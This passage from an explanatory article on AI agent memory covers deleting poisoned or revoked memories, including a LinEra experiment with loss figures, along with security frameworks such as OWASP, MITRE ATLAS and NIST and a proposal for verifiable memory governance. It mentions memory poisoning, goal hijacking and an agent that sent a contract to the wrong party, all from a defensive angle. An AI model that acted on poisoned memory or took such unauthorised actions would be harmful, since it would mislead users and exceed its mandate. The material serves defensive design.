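$L$ selects the memory in active use and leaves out audit logs. $P_t$ removes anything covered by current deletion requests or forbidden by current access rules. If the agent has already sent a contract to Mallory, someone has to find that action in its logs and deal with it separately.

Deleting a record and everything derived from it can also destroy a lot of useful memory. LinEra, a system that Lin and colleagues describe, records every source the model could see when it wrote a memory. Deleting any one of those sources makes the memory unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, the system deleted 1% of the messages and answered questions from what remained. The test compared answer quality, measured by F1 score, before and after the deletion.

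| How the agent wrote its memories | Derived memories lost | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| From whole sessions | 73.0% | 27.8 → 13.8 |
| From four messages at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 → 30.7 |

The number of messages behind each memory accounts for the difference. If each message has a 1% chance of deletion, a memory that depends on $n$ messages has a $1 - 0.99^n$ chance of being lost. With four messages this is 3.9%, close to the measured figure. A loss of 73% corresponds to about 130 messages per memory. An agent that writes small records with few sources is therefore much easier to repair, and in this test it also gave slightly better answers before any deletion.

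The scores come from before the agent had rebuilt any memories. It could write new summaries from the remaining messages, but this would take more model calls. The method also deletes any memory the agent wrote while a poisoned source was visible, even if the source had no influence on it. A system that estimates influence could keep more memories, but it might also keep some poisoned ones.

### What the security frameworks cover

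Several organisations publish frameworks that help developers decide which of these defences they need. The frameworks classify different things, and none is legally binding by itself, although a contract or regulation could require a company to follow one.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, ranks broad risks and suggests ways to reduce them. One entry covers memory and context poisoning, and others cover risks such as goal hijacking and tool misuse. Most entries concern attacks, but the one on cascading failures also applies when an accidental error spreads from one agent to another.

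MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies and countermeasures. Security teams can use it to plan simulated attacks. Each entry describes something an adversary does, so the catalogue doesn't cover an agent that simply stops searching too early.

Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems is broader because it covers both security and safety. It includes hallucinations and misread instructions as well as memory poisoning. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, also covers ordinary errors, because its criteria for trustworthy AI include validity and reliability. It describes how organisations can identify, measure and manage their risks, but it predates most of today's agents. In January 2026, NIST's AI centre asked the public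 for advice on securing agents.

Lin and colleagues propose more specific requirements for memory, which they call verifiable memory governance:

- **Write authorization.** Every record comes from an identified source with permission to write it.
- **Provenance visibility.** An auditor can trace every record to its origin, through any summaries.
- **Principal-scoped retrieval.** Each user or agent can retrieve only the records it has permission to see.
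- **Rollbackability.** The system can restore an earlier memory without undoing later deletions.
- **Verified forgetting.** After a deletion, the chance that test queries expose the deleted content stays below a limit chosen in advance.

A system that stored nothing useful could pass all five. Lin and colleagues therefore add a test of usefulness, where $U_D$ is the agent's score on tasks that need memory, $U_D^{\emptyset}$ is its score with memory switched off, and $u_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable score:

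$$U_D \geq u_{\min} > U_D^{\emptyset}$$

The minimum must be higher than the agent could reach without memory, so a system that blocked every record would fail. These requirements are still a proposal, and most of the researchers behind it work for one company, MemTensor. They also deal more with control over memory than with whether its contents are true. If an authorised colleague saved a false claim with a complete history, the system would still meet all five requirements.

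Even the broader frameworks help little with ordinary policy errors. Developers can use them to classify "Sam Nujoma" as a wrong answer to the Namibia question, but not to test whether the agent should have searched again. To find that fault, developers still need to measure the agent's trajectories, and to correct it they need methods such as SAAS or READ-GATE.
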